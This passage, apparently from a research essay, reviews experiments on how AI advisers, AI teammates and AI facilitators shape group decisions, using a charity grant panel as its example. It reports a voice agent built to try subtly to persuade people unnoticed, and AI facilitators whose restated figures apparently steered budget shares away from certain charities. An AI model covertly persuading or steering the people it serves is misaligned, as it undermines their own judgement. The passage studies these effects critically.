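In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI. In the last, the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same. The second experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers was 28 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it.

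Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for advice less often, and in the second experiment the share of correct answers among those with AI rose from 10 to 17 per cent. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so answering made sense only when the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI declined only 2 per cent of the questions, though at that accuracy they would have done far better to decline most of them.

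The AI was designed to be wrong, and participants had no way of knowing that. It is reasonable for someone who expects good advice to answer more questions once they have it, and with a reliable adviser many of those extra answers would be correct. The films also have little in common with medical research. But people in other settings are probably also more willing to give an answer when one is available. This matters more for a group than for one person, because a single doubter can be enough to stop a panel. If each of three reviewers independently has a 36 per cent chance of saying "I don't know", there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one will say it. If each has a 6 per cent chance, that falls to 17 per cent.

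### Public and private answers

The analysts and the film-watchers decided without colleagues listening. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) used a version of Asch's experiment to compare an AI's influence with that of a group of people. Their 165 participants in Russia faced 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without any influence. A second group joined a video call with six other people, who all worked for the experimenters. Two more groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. The voice gave one group only its answers, and for the other it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the six people or the voice gave answers that went against accepted norms. Everyone outside the control group said their own answer aloud and also wrote one on a private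 form.

| Source of influence | Conformity index (lower means more conformity) | Spoken and written answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

An AI that gave reasons had about as much effect as six people, and the difference was not significant. An AI that gave only answers had much less effect. In interviews, people given only answers tended to say the system must be badly trained. One said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

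Venerina and colleagues conclude that people mostly complied with the human majority, while those who heard the AI's reasons changed their minds. The first claim is convincing because over half the answers that people gave in front of the others differed from what they wrote down. The second is less convincing because participants who heard the AI had no colleagues to please, so they had little reason to say one thing and write another, whatever they believed. The experiment also compared one AI that gave reasons with six people who gave none. Separating the effect of the reasons from the effect of the source would require some of the human majorities to give reasons too.

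Both influences operate at once on a grant panel. The AI's reasons may convince the statistician, who then repeats them to the clinician in front of the director, and the clinician may agree aloud without being convinced. An organisation that compared private and spoken scores only for the statistician would miss the clinician's compliance, which the AI's advice indirectly caused.

### What colleagues do to reliance

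*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI's help to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, even though a group has more people who could notice an error. But groups were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and their accuracy was more equal across different kinds of defendant. They were also more willing to give the AI credit for correct decisions. The study predates current AI advisers, which can argue for a recommendation and answer objections, so it is better evidence of which effects may occur than of how large they would be.

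Majority voting can make a group rely on an AI more than its members do individually, even if none of them changes their mind. If each of three reviewers independently follows the AI 60 per cent of the time, a majority follows it 65 per cent of the time. At 86 per cent, the figure in the analysts' trial, a majority follows it 95 per cent of the time. Voting can also reduce reliance. If each reviewer follows the AI only 40 per cent of the time, a majority does so 35 per cent of the time. Discussion can improve on voting only if the members who disagree with the AI speak up and have reasons the others find convincing.

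Being seen to use an AI can also make people rely on it less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studied workers who gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, and could then revise their answer. Without help, no worker was more accurate than the AI, and all of them improved with its advice. They improved less when their reliance on it was visible. Of the workers who would have become more accurate than the AI by combining its advice with their own judgement, one in four failed to do so because their reliance was visible.

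Other people can increase or decrease a person's reliance on an AI. These two studies are too different to establish a pattern, but the direction of the effect may well depend on how following the AI reflects on a person.

A worker whose manager is watching may worry that agreeing with the AI looks like a lack of skill. A reviewer on a panel whose director has praised the system has more to explain when disagreeing with it. A charity could find out which of these pressures applies by showing some panels who consulted the AI and keeping this private in others.

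### When the AI has read the same files

Reviewers who read an application and then consult an AI that has read the same one may treat its agreement as new evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines this mistake for one person and one AI, whereas the earlier two-reviewer calculation concerned the errors that two people share. Zewe (2026) reported on this MIT research on 30 November 2026 in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

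The charity's hidden profile shows how the mistake works. A reviewer knows three facts for A and four for B. These already include the AI's one fact for A and four for B, so the AI's recommendation of B should change nothing. A reviewer who treats the AI's facts as new counts four facts for A and eight for B. Only four facts for A remain for this reviewer to hear, and even hearing all four would produce a tie at eight each.

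The next table gives the AI's facts different weights. The last column again uses an assumed 30 per cent chance that each missing fact comes up in discussion.

| Weight on the AI's facts | Count for A | Count for B | Missing facts needed for A to lead | Chance of hearing enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 2 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 | 8% |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | More than exist | 0% |

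Kong and colleagues make this precise for a choice between two answers. Each piece of evidence shifts the odds towards one answer or the other, and a person adds up the shifts on a logarithmic scale. Someone who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

*ℓ*ₕ + *b* *ℓ*ₐ

where *ℓ*ₕ is the total from the person's own evidence, *ℓ*ₐ is the total from the AI's, and *b* is the person's trust in the AI. The overlap, *v*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Kong and colleagues call the mistake correlation neglect. A person who avoided it would give the AI less weight as *v* rises, and none at all when *v* is 1, as in the grant example.

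With full trust (*b* = 1), their formula for accuracy implies that the AI makes the person less accurate whenever it has less than 2*v* − 1 times as much evidence as the person. If at most half of its evidence is old news, it therefore never does harm, which agrees with *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an earlier model of the same problem. Suppose instead that the overlap is 80 per cent, and that a reviewer with 50 pieces of evidence is right 76.0 per cent of the time alone:

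| Pieces of evidence the AI has | Pieces the reviewer already had | Reviewer's accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.0% |
| 10 | 8 | 75.4% |
| 30 | 24 | 76.0% |
| 50 | 40 | 77.2% |

At first, making the AI more capable makes the reviewer worse, because the reviewer double-counts most of the evidence it adds. Its new evidence outweighs the double-counting only when there are more than 30 pieces. The losses are small, however, and under the formula they never exceed about 1.4 percentage points at full trust. The hidden profile is more worrying because the double-counted facts all favour the wrong project and make reviewers harder to persuade when a colleague finally mentions facts that favour the right one.

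Low trust can offset the mistake. In the hidden-profile table, a reviewer who gives the AI's facts a quarter of their proper weight doesn't need to hear more from colleagues than a reviewer who ignores the AI. Kong and colleagues therefore advise against always raising trust to the full amount. They sort situations into three regions, depending on whether the person with the AI, the person alone or the AI alone is most accurate.

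The model was tested on ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Help raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave the AI only 0.285 of the weight that would be ideal under the model. GPT-4o alone did better than the people who used it, and those people would have gained about 2.6 points by trusting it the right amount. Llama users would have gained almost nothing. The overlap in these data was fairly small, so they provide little evidence of how much people double-count, and the harm from double-counting remains mostly a prediction. Both language models are also old, and a stronger AI would more often do better alone than with a person.

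A charity can reduce the overlap by choosing what the AI reads. If the AI reads only the application forms, it mostly repeats evidence the reviewers already have. Searching published trials for results the applicants left out lets it add new evidence.

### What an adviser can add

Much of the pessimism about AI advice comes from comparing people who use AI with the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did worse on average by this measure, mainly on decision tasks. In one example, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, people with AI 69 per cent and the AI alone 73 per cent. For a charity that does not intend to let software award its grants, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and in this example adding AI raised their accuracy by 14 percentage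 points.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people gained 16 to 24 percentage points by working with an AI, and gained even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice and people could not discuss it, they gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong. This is some reason to prefer an adviser that reviewers can question over one that issues a score, although the two datasets may differ in other ways.

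People who rely heavily on AI can also get good results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions while seeing two AI responses, and only 7.7 per cent of their final answers differed from both. They were right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with little more than a third when answering alone. Always picking the better AI for each question would have given a lower score, about three-quarters.

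These studies mostly concern questions with known answers. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work closer to a panel's, in a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They were randomly assigned to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. AI significantly improved performance, and individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions.

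Matching a pair's performance on a product proposal does not show that a manager can replace the second person with an AI. A colleague may later have to carry out the plan, and can object to it with some authority. The grant panel includes a patient representative partly because patients should have a say, and measuring the quality of the panel's decisions would not show whether they had one.

### Integrated expertise or less variety

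The experiment's other main finding was that research and development staff and commercial staff both produced balanced proposals when they used AI. Without it, research and development staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe this as breaking down the barriers between departments. They used the term "expertise sharing" in the working paper and "expertise integration" in the 2026 journal version.

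Integration is a fair description if each proposal now takes account of considerations that its author would otherwise have missed. An engineer can ask an AI what a product would cost to market and get a sensible answer without waiting for a meeting. But the answer draws on general knowledge about marketing. It won't reflect the fact that one retailer has just dropped a similar product unless somebody tells the AI, and the commercial colleague in the next office might know this. Similarly, an AI could remind the statistician to ask whether patients want a treatment, but only the patient representative knows that patients helped to design project A. A balanced proposal may therefore contain none of the facts that only colleagues know.

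The narrowing gap also doesn't show how much variety was lost, because it is only the difference between two departments' averages. On a scale from 0 for purely technical to 100 for purely commercial, for example, the departments might average 30 and 70 without AI and both average 50 with it. The company would have lost much of its variety if proposals within each department still differed as little as before, but perhaps none if each department's proposals now spread over the whole scale. Measuring the loss would require comparing individual proposals with one another, including those from the same department.

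How much a loss of variety matters depends on whether an organisation carries out all the proposals or only the best. Suppose the quality of ten independent proposals averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. The best should score about 65. If AI raises the average to 55 but halves the standard deviation, the best should score about 63. A company that carries out every proposal gains five points on average from the AI, while one that carries out only the best loses nearly three. The numbers are invented, but they show how AI could improve nearly everybody's work and still leave an organisation with a worse final choice.

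For a grant panel, the charity should make the comparison separately for the reviewers' scores and for their reasons. Three reviewers who give project A similar scores for different reasons have probably each contributed something. If their reasons are also the same, and came from an AI, the three reviews together are worth little more to the charity than one.

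## Adding an AI as a team member

An AI that advises reviewers separately can tell the clinician one thing and the statistician another without either finding out. If the AI speaks in the meeting instead, all three reviewers get the same message at the same time and can challenge it together. But the AI then takes up meeting time, and its presence may change what the reviewers say to one another.

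Research on "AI teammates" often blurs this difference. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of this research, found that most studies report that people could perceive the AI, but not which people. Some published findings about teams may therefore be about private advice.

### Who talks and who answers

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published by Nixon, Choi and colleagues in July 2026, reports an experiment on how an AI member affects its human teammates. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes it in detail. In teams of three, about 80 students at the University of California, Irvine, discussed by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen teams consisted entirely of students. The other 16 had two students and an AI running on Google's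 Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and instructed to act as a team member.

The AI participated more than either student in all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information than theirs. The students took up the AI's points about as much as it took up theirs, but they responded to each other less than students in the all-human teams did. Their average responsivity was 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-human teams, and their social impact was 0.068, compared with 0.099. Each student also participated less, even though there were fewer students to share the conversation.

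Students with an AI reported lower status, meaning that they felt less strongly that everyone had an equal voice. They also reported a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though this difference was of borderline statistical significance. The more an AI dominated a team's conversation, the less valued the students felt (a correlation of −0.52). With 16 teams, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the link could be strong or almost absent. Graffius (2026), a consultant who reviewed the study in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the experiment didn't vary how much the AI talked. The link could also arise because an AI fills the silence in a team whose members are already getting on badly.

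Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of team grew during the discussion, and concluded that the social drawback is immediate. That is plausible, but 33 teams are too few to rule out gradual change. With 16 teams in one condition and 17 in the other, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, and could easily miss a smaller one. The discussion also lasted only 18 minutes, so it can't show whether colleagues would adapt over several months.

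Another difficulty is that the AI took a student's place, so each student in an AI team had one human colleague to respond to instead of two. This could have lowered responsivity whatever the AI did. A comparison with pairs of students working without an AI would have shown whether it did, but the experiment included no such pairs.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory provides weak evidence that having one fewer human teammate is not enough to lower students' responsivity. In Choi and colleagues' 2025 study, a GPT-4 agent likewise took the third student's place in 37 of 74 teams. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by how much they would help survivors of a crash on the moon or in a frozen wilderness. The AI wrote messages nearly three times as long as the students' and often repeated itself. Yet students who worked with it were about as responsive (0.092 on average) as those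 in all-human teams (0.080), and their social impact was also about the same.

The 2025 result is also evidence that an AI member does not always make people respond less to one another. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say why the results differ. One possible reason is that ranking items creates clerical work that students can hand to an AI, while a moral dilemma creates less of it. Choi and colleagues describe students who treated their AI as a "secretary" and asked it to go over the list again. But students also asked the AI whether particular items mattered, so they handed over some of the judgement too.

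The AI also handled casual conversation poorly. When one student ended a discussion with "fire", meaning the team had done well, the AI replied that fire cannot burn on the moon.

Teams that communicate by voice can also talk less when one member is an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI member talked less and performed worse than all-human teams, while the AI talked more than its human teammates. As the task got harder, people in all-human teams talked slightly more, while those in teams with an AI talked less. The paper suggests that people with an AI teammate may concentrate on their own part of the work when it gets hard. If reviewers do the same, a panel would have less discussion of difficult cases, which need it most.

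### How an AI's words spread

An AI can influence what people say to one another after it has stopped talking. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) tested this in two experiments. In one, 97 people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had instructions to be either warm or formal. Each person then discussed the work with an interviewer for about five minutes, without the AI.

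Each time people spoke, they used an average of 3.00 words that their own ChatGPT had used, compared with 2.79 words that ChatGPT had shown someone in the other condition. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about one extra word for every five times a person spoke.

The other experiment is closer to a panel meeting. It put 69 people in 20 teams, and each team spent 40 minutes on a video call working out what made certain treasure chests "cursed". A voice assistant called the Puzzle Master played recorded messages at fixed times. The researchers randomly assigned whether its hints were useful and whether its voice sounded human or robotic.

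Every team had the assistant, so Riedl and colleagues could not compare teams with and without it. Instead they compared the team's words for things the assistant had just mentioned with its words for things the assistant had not. If a team had been saying "diamonds" and switched to "gems" just after the assistant said "gems", that counted as influence. For the most important objects in the puzzle, the share of mentions that used the assistant's term changed as follows:

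| | Useful hints | Useless hints |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | +15 percentage points | +11 |
| Robotic voice | +6 | −1 |

Each of these four conditions had only five teams, so the exact figures are uncertain. When the voice was human, the gap between useful and useless hints was not statistically significant.

Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. For a grant panel, this may matter more than vocabulary. If an AI brings up the budget, the reviewers may spend the next five minutes on it, and the patient representative may never mention that patients helped to design project A.

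The assistant had this influence although 77 per cent of participants did not consider it part of the team, and most did not trust it. So an organisation can't rule out influence by telling people that the AI is only a tool. But Riedl and colleagues think a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects, so the experiment may show the effects of supplied wording more than those of AI. If an AI keeps calling project A "the unproven project", the reviewers may start using the phrase too.

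Riedl and colleagues also counted pronouns to gauge how close each team was. Teams whose assistant gave useless hints in a robotic voice seemed the most united, perhaps because they could all complain about the assistant. Teams that got useless hints in a human voice rarely said "we". Five teams per condition are too few to support this idea.

### What the AI member knows

The Irvine experiments mainly measured conversation, while *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) measured decision quality with a hidden profile. In the study, 215 students in 81 teams chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. Everyone knew the same 16 facts, which made the best candidate look weak. The other 24 facts came in three sets of eight, each known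 to only one team member.

In 56 of the teams, the experimenters introduced a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, as part of the team. The people talked face to face and typed questions to Alex on a laptop. Nobody told them how much it knew. The experiment compared three ways of distributing the facts:

| | Three people, no AI | Three people, Alex knows every fact | Two people, Alex has the third person's facts |
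|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Common facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Scattered facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Bias towards mentioning common facts | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| Followed Alex's advice | – | 79% | 41% |

Zercher and colleagues calculate the bias by dividing the percentage of common facts mentioned by the sum of the two percentages. Without AI, this is 58/(58 + 39), or about 60 per cent. A team without bias would score 50 per cent.

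When Alex had all the information, it almost eliminated this bias and made people's first preferences matter less. Of the seven teams without AI that chose correctly, six had a member who had favoured the best candidate from the start. With a fully informed Alex, having such a member made no significant difference.

The success rate rose by 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 15 to 65. Even the low end would be a worthwhile gain. However, Alex recommended the best candidate whenever it had all the facts, so nine of the 28 teams would have done better by simply asking it.

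The successful teams may have been persuaded by Alex's facts or may have deferred to its recommendation. Of the 22 teams that got Alex to list all its facts, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the six that did not. This suggests that the facts mattered more than the recommendation. But the teams chose what to ask, and those that asked for all the facts may have been more careful to begin with.

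When Alex had only one person's facts, team members trusted it less, questioned it more and asked it to repeat itself. They talked more about the facts that only Alex knew than about those that only one person knew, yet made no better choices than teams without AI. Zercher and colleagues suggest that people became suspicious because nobody could confirm what Alex told them. Facts that only one person knows are just as hard to confirm, but in the videos people often seemed more surprised by Alex's.

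These teams were right to reject Alex's advice, because it had only 24 of the 40 facts and recommended a weaker candidate. But they also mistakenly discounted its facts, which were all true. A grant panel could avoid this mistake by asking an AI member for the facts it has before asking for a recommendation.

The success rates were similar, at 28 and 29 per cent, but the interval for the gap runs from about −24 to +25 percentage points, so a partly informed AI could still help or harm considerably. Alex also took a person's place in that condition, as the AI did in Irvine, so the comparison is between an AI and a third human. It does not test the effect of adding an AI to a charity's existing panel, which would keep all its reviewers.

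GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, which would handle a list of 40 facts more reliably. But even a current model can't use information it hasn't been given. The charity's AI has only the application files, so it has less information than Alex did in either condition and would recommend B. It could come close to the fully informed Alex if, before the meeting, each reviewer typed in what they knew.

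### One person and one AI

An AI working with only one person cannot disrupt conversation between colleagues. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a workspace where both could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit the finished ads.

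People with an AI partner made 50 per cent more ads per worker than people with a human partner. If only people count as workers, one person with an AI made three ads for every four made by two people working together. Replacing half the staff with AI would then raise output per employee but reduce total output.

The AI teams wrote better text but produced worse images, and their ads were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran the ads on the social network X, where people saw them about 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well overall, perhaps because the AI teams' better text made up for their worse images.

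People paired with an AI sent 56 per cent more messages than people paired with each other, and a larger share of these were suggestions, instructions and plans. They also made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17 per cent more of the work. Pairs of people sent more messages that built rapport or expressed concern.

Friendly talk was associated with higher output when both partners were human, but people who chatted more in this way with an AI partner produced fewer ads, and the ads were of lower quality. Ju and Aral did not assign anyone a way of talking, so this may reflect the kind of people who chat to an AI. If the pattern is causal, a reviewer on a mixed team would have to be brisk with the AI and sociable with colleagues in the same conversation, which nobody in this experiment had to do.

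### A seat at the table

In a spoken meeting, only one participant can usefully talk at a time. If three reviewers share 30 minutes equally, each gets ten minutes, but only six if an AI talks for 12. Text chat has no such limit, but the students in Irvine still participated less when an AI was there. Graffius notes that the 2026 AI could write at most 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) at a time, and it still dominated every team. Limiting how often an AI speaks may work better than limiting how long it speaks.

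An AI's standing also depends on where the software places it. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, built a voice agent that could join video calls and try subtly to persuade people. Eighteen pairs of people each used it in three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the agent appears | When it takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Roundtable | At the table with both people | Whenever it chooses |
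| Peripheral | Away from the table, but in view | When someone invites it |
| Breakout | In a separate private room | When someone goes in to talk to it |

People cooperated more and examined the agent's contributions more critically when it was in the shared space. They also felt obliged to respond to it, as they would to a person, which gave it more chances to influence them. A reviewer may find it harder to cut off an AI speaking in front of colleagues than to close a chat window.

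In the breakout arrangement, each person could decide which of the agent's ideas to bring back to the discussion. This protected the conversation between the two people but also made them more competitive, because they used the agent to strengthen their own side. They didn't notice when it tried to persuade them, because its attempts came across as support for what they already thought. Similarly, the analysts in the randomised-lean trial repeated an agent's arguments without mentioning the agent.

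Moving an AI out of the meeting may hide its influence without reducing it. A panel could compromise by keeping the AI visible but letting it speak only when invited. However, Johnson and colleagues changed the agent's visibility and people's control over it at the same time, so their experiment cannot show which change made the difference or what would happen under this compromise. They also studied pairs, which have no majority to join.

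### When an AI member is worth having

The hidden profile lets us compare what an AI contributes with the conversation it displaces. For each grant reviewer, A starts one fact short of a tie, so the reviewer must hear two of the four missing facts before A pulls ahead.

Suppose an AI joins and the reviewers talk less. The next table shows the chance that a reviewer comes to favour A, depending on whether the AI also brings a new fact for A, such as a published trial that the applicants left out. That fact would bring the reviewer's count to four against four, so hearing any one of the missing facts would be enough for the reviewer to favour A.

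| Chance that each missing fact comes up | AI adds nothing new | AI adds one new fact for A |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (reviewers talk as before) | 35% | 76% |
| 20% | 18% | 59% |
| 10% | 5% | 34% |

An AI that only repeats what everyone knows does harm as soon as it makes the reviewers talk less. If the AI adds one useful fact, it could make the reviewers mention two-thirds fewer of their own facts and still leave the panel about as well off as before. But the new fact could just as easily favour B. A reviewer would then need to hear three of the missing facts, and the chance of that is 8 per cent even if the reviewers talk as much as before.

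These numbers are invented, but they may explain why the experiments give such different impressions. The AIs in Irvine talked a lot but added little new, while the fully informed Alex supplied facts that people had failed to share. Alex also answered questions instead of joining in whenever it could. A charity would do well to give its AI information that the reviewers lack and let them decide when to hear from it.

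The calculation leaves out how people feel about working together. In Irvine, students with an AI teammate felt less equal to the others, whereas the Procter & Gamble staff studied by Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported more positive emotions when they used AI. Enjoying a task is different from feeling that colleagues listen, so both findings could hold in the same office. If the patient representative feels unheard and resigns, the charity may make a better decision this year but several worse ones later.

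Most of the evidence about conversation comes from students who had no boss present and little reason to worry about working together again. Colleagues who know one another may keep talking whatever the AI does, or they may welcome a reason to talk less. A charity could test this by running some panels with three reviewers and others with three reviewers and an AI, then counting how many facts known to only one reviewer come up in each. Neither Irvine experiment made that comparison, because in both the AI took the place of a person.

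## Using an AI to run the discussion

A charity can also have an AI facilitate the panel's meeting without letting it vote or recommend a project. The facilitator still decides whom to call on, whose reasons to ask for, what to repeat and when to suggest a compromise, and any of these choices can change the award.

Suppose the facilitator opens by asking the three grant reviewers which project they prefer. All three say B, and there is little left to discuss. If it instead asks the patient representative for anything nobody has mentioned, the two facts that only this reviewer knows may come out. Suppose the question raises the chance that each fact is mentioned from 30 to 90 per cent. The clinician and the statistician then each have a 90 per cent chance of hearing enough to favour A, up from 35 per cent, and if both vote for A, it has a majority.

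Asking for reasons can slow down a panel that is agreeing too quickly. But if the facilitator asks only the person who disagrees, that person has to defend their position while the majority doesn't.

Summaries can change the tone of what people said as well as leave things out. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four older language models on interviews and product reviews. Most of them changed the framing in about 15 per cent of their summaries, for example by making a positive review sound neutral. A summary could also make a clinician's praise for A's pilot study sound neutral.

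A facilitator can calculate a compromise in several ways that sound fair. If three reviewers want to give A 60, 50 and 10 per cent of a $1 million budget, the average is 40 per cent, the median is 50 and the midpoint between the highest and lowest is 35. The facilitator's choice of method can therefore change A's share by up to $150,000.

### More facts, but no better choice

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested facilitation on a hidden profile with 1,475 people. They formed 281 groups of five, and each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. If each good fact counts as 1 and each bad fact as −1, the best city scored 6 on all the facts and the runner-up scored 2. On the facts any one member had, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city scored only 1 or 2. Every member therefore started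 with reason to prefer the same wrong city, just as every grant reviewer has reason to prefer B.

Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a reminder at the start that people might have different information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant without special training or GPT-4o. The human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions, to get everyone to share what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. The AI wrote every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

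| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member shared a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups that would have chosen it by scoring the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

The AI got more facts out of people, mainly the least active members. It addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that calling on a silent person in front of everyone creates social pressure to contribute. Human facilitators may have found this awkward, since almost a quarter never did it.

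The extra facts did not improve the choice. The difference between 23 and 31 per cent is not significant, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −23 to +6 percentage points, so the AI might have helped a little or done considerable harm.

The last row of the table helps to explain why. If groups had scored every mentioned fact perfectly, the AI would have raised the share choosing the best city only from 60 to 63 per cent. But at least 40 per cent of the AI groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city and still did not choose it. An extra point for the runner-up halved the odds of choosing the best city over it, while an extra point for the best city raised those odds by only about half. Members apparently gave more weight to facts about the city they already liked. Sharing more facts may also have left less time to think about them.

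### A facilitator that did improve the choice

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had much better results in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private one. The facilitators ran on GPT-5 and could not see the candidates' ratings. After each new message, the system scored from 0 to 100 how much a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a challenge to an early consensus would help. It stepped in only if one scored above 70.

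All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33 per cent), and in 26 of 46 groups with either kind of AI facilitator (57 per cent).

Better timing may have helped, but the task was also easier in two ways. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had no shared wrong favourite to give up. The experimenters also told everyone that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a group that had collected the facts only needed to count those ratings. The grant panel has neither advantage, but it could approximate the second by agreeing before the meeting on how to weigh different kinds of evidence.

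To count as successful, a group also had to be both right and unanimous. Facilitated groups had at least four times the odds of agreeing on a candidate, right or wrong. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 60 per cent of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous. Four times the odds would make that about 86 per cent. If unanimous groups were right equally often in both conditions, the success rate would rise from 33 to 47 per cent purely because more groups agreed. Much of the gain could therefore come from persuading the last person to agree.

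The groups' discussions are compatible with this explanation. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which was not significantly more than groups without one, yet they succeeded as often as groups with a shared facilitator. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people accept facts that went against their first preference.

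Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions. Some participants with private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages. A grant panel has another reason to prefer a shared facilitator, because reviewers can object to a slanted summary only if they can see it.

### How a facilitator can move money

In both of these tasks one option was best. The charity-allocation experiments by Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind are closer to a grant decision, because reasonable people can disagree about how much each charity should get. The two experiments involved 879 people. The second tested two AI facilitators. One mainly summarised, while the other, which the researchers call principles-based, watched for problems such as hasty agreement or one person dominating, and usually responded with a question.

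Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly, but groups without AI already reached 95.9 out of 100, so a perfect facilitator could have added only 4.1 points. Members also had the same information and little reason to disagree, so the result is weak evidence of what an AI could do for a divided panel.

The facilitators changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The task had no right answer, so the lower shares were not necessarily worse.

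Parisi and colleagues treat these shifts as exploratory, because steering was not one of their planned research questions and they did not choose the number of groups with the aim of detecting it. But the p-values were below 0.001, and a standard correction for 18 comparisons (nine charities, two facilitators) would require them to be below 0.0028. If the test counted groups rather than individuals, chance is fairly unlikely to explain the shifts. A repeat of the experiment that named this charity in advance would be a better test.

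After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that facilitators often restate the splits members propose, which can turn an unusual split into an anchor, a figure that people adjust from when they might otherwise have ignored it. In one discussion from the first experiment, a member had given two animal charities 40 per cent each and an orphans' charity 20 per cent. Another had given the animal charities 50 per cent each but offered to change. The AI restated both splits, and nine seconds later the first member offered to switch to 50 per cent each. The AI then put that split to the group and asked for everyone's consent. The orphans' charity ended up with nothing, although the two original splits gave it an average of 10 per cent.

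The AI had also asked twice whether anyone wanted to leave something for the orphans, and all three members preferred animals, so they might have reached the same result without it. The fault is clearer in another transcript, where a facilitator running on GPT-5 mini kept averaging the members' figures into new proposals. One member asked for 40-40-20 and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. The AI instead entered 40 for the rainforest and 20 for aid to Sudan, so its next proposal gave the rainforest nearly seven points too many and Sudan nearly seven too few. Time ran out before anyone replied.

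Anchoring plausibly explains how a group gets attached to a figure, but not why the figure would be low for one particular charity. That would require the unusual proposals to have been mostly low, or the AI to have repeated the low ones more often. The larger shift also came from the facilitator that mainly asked questions, which an explanation based on summaries doesn't easily account for. An experiment could test the mechanism directly by randomizing whose proposed split the AI restates first.

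### Feeling included and being included

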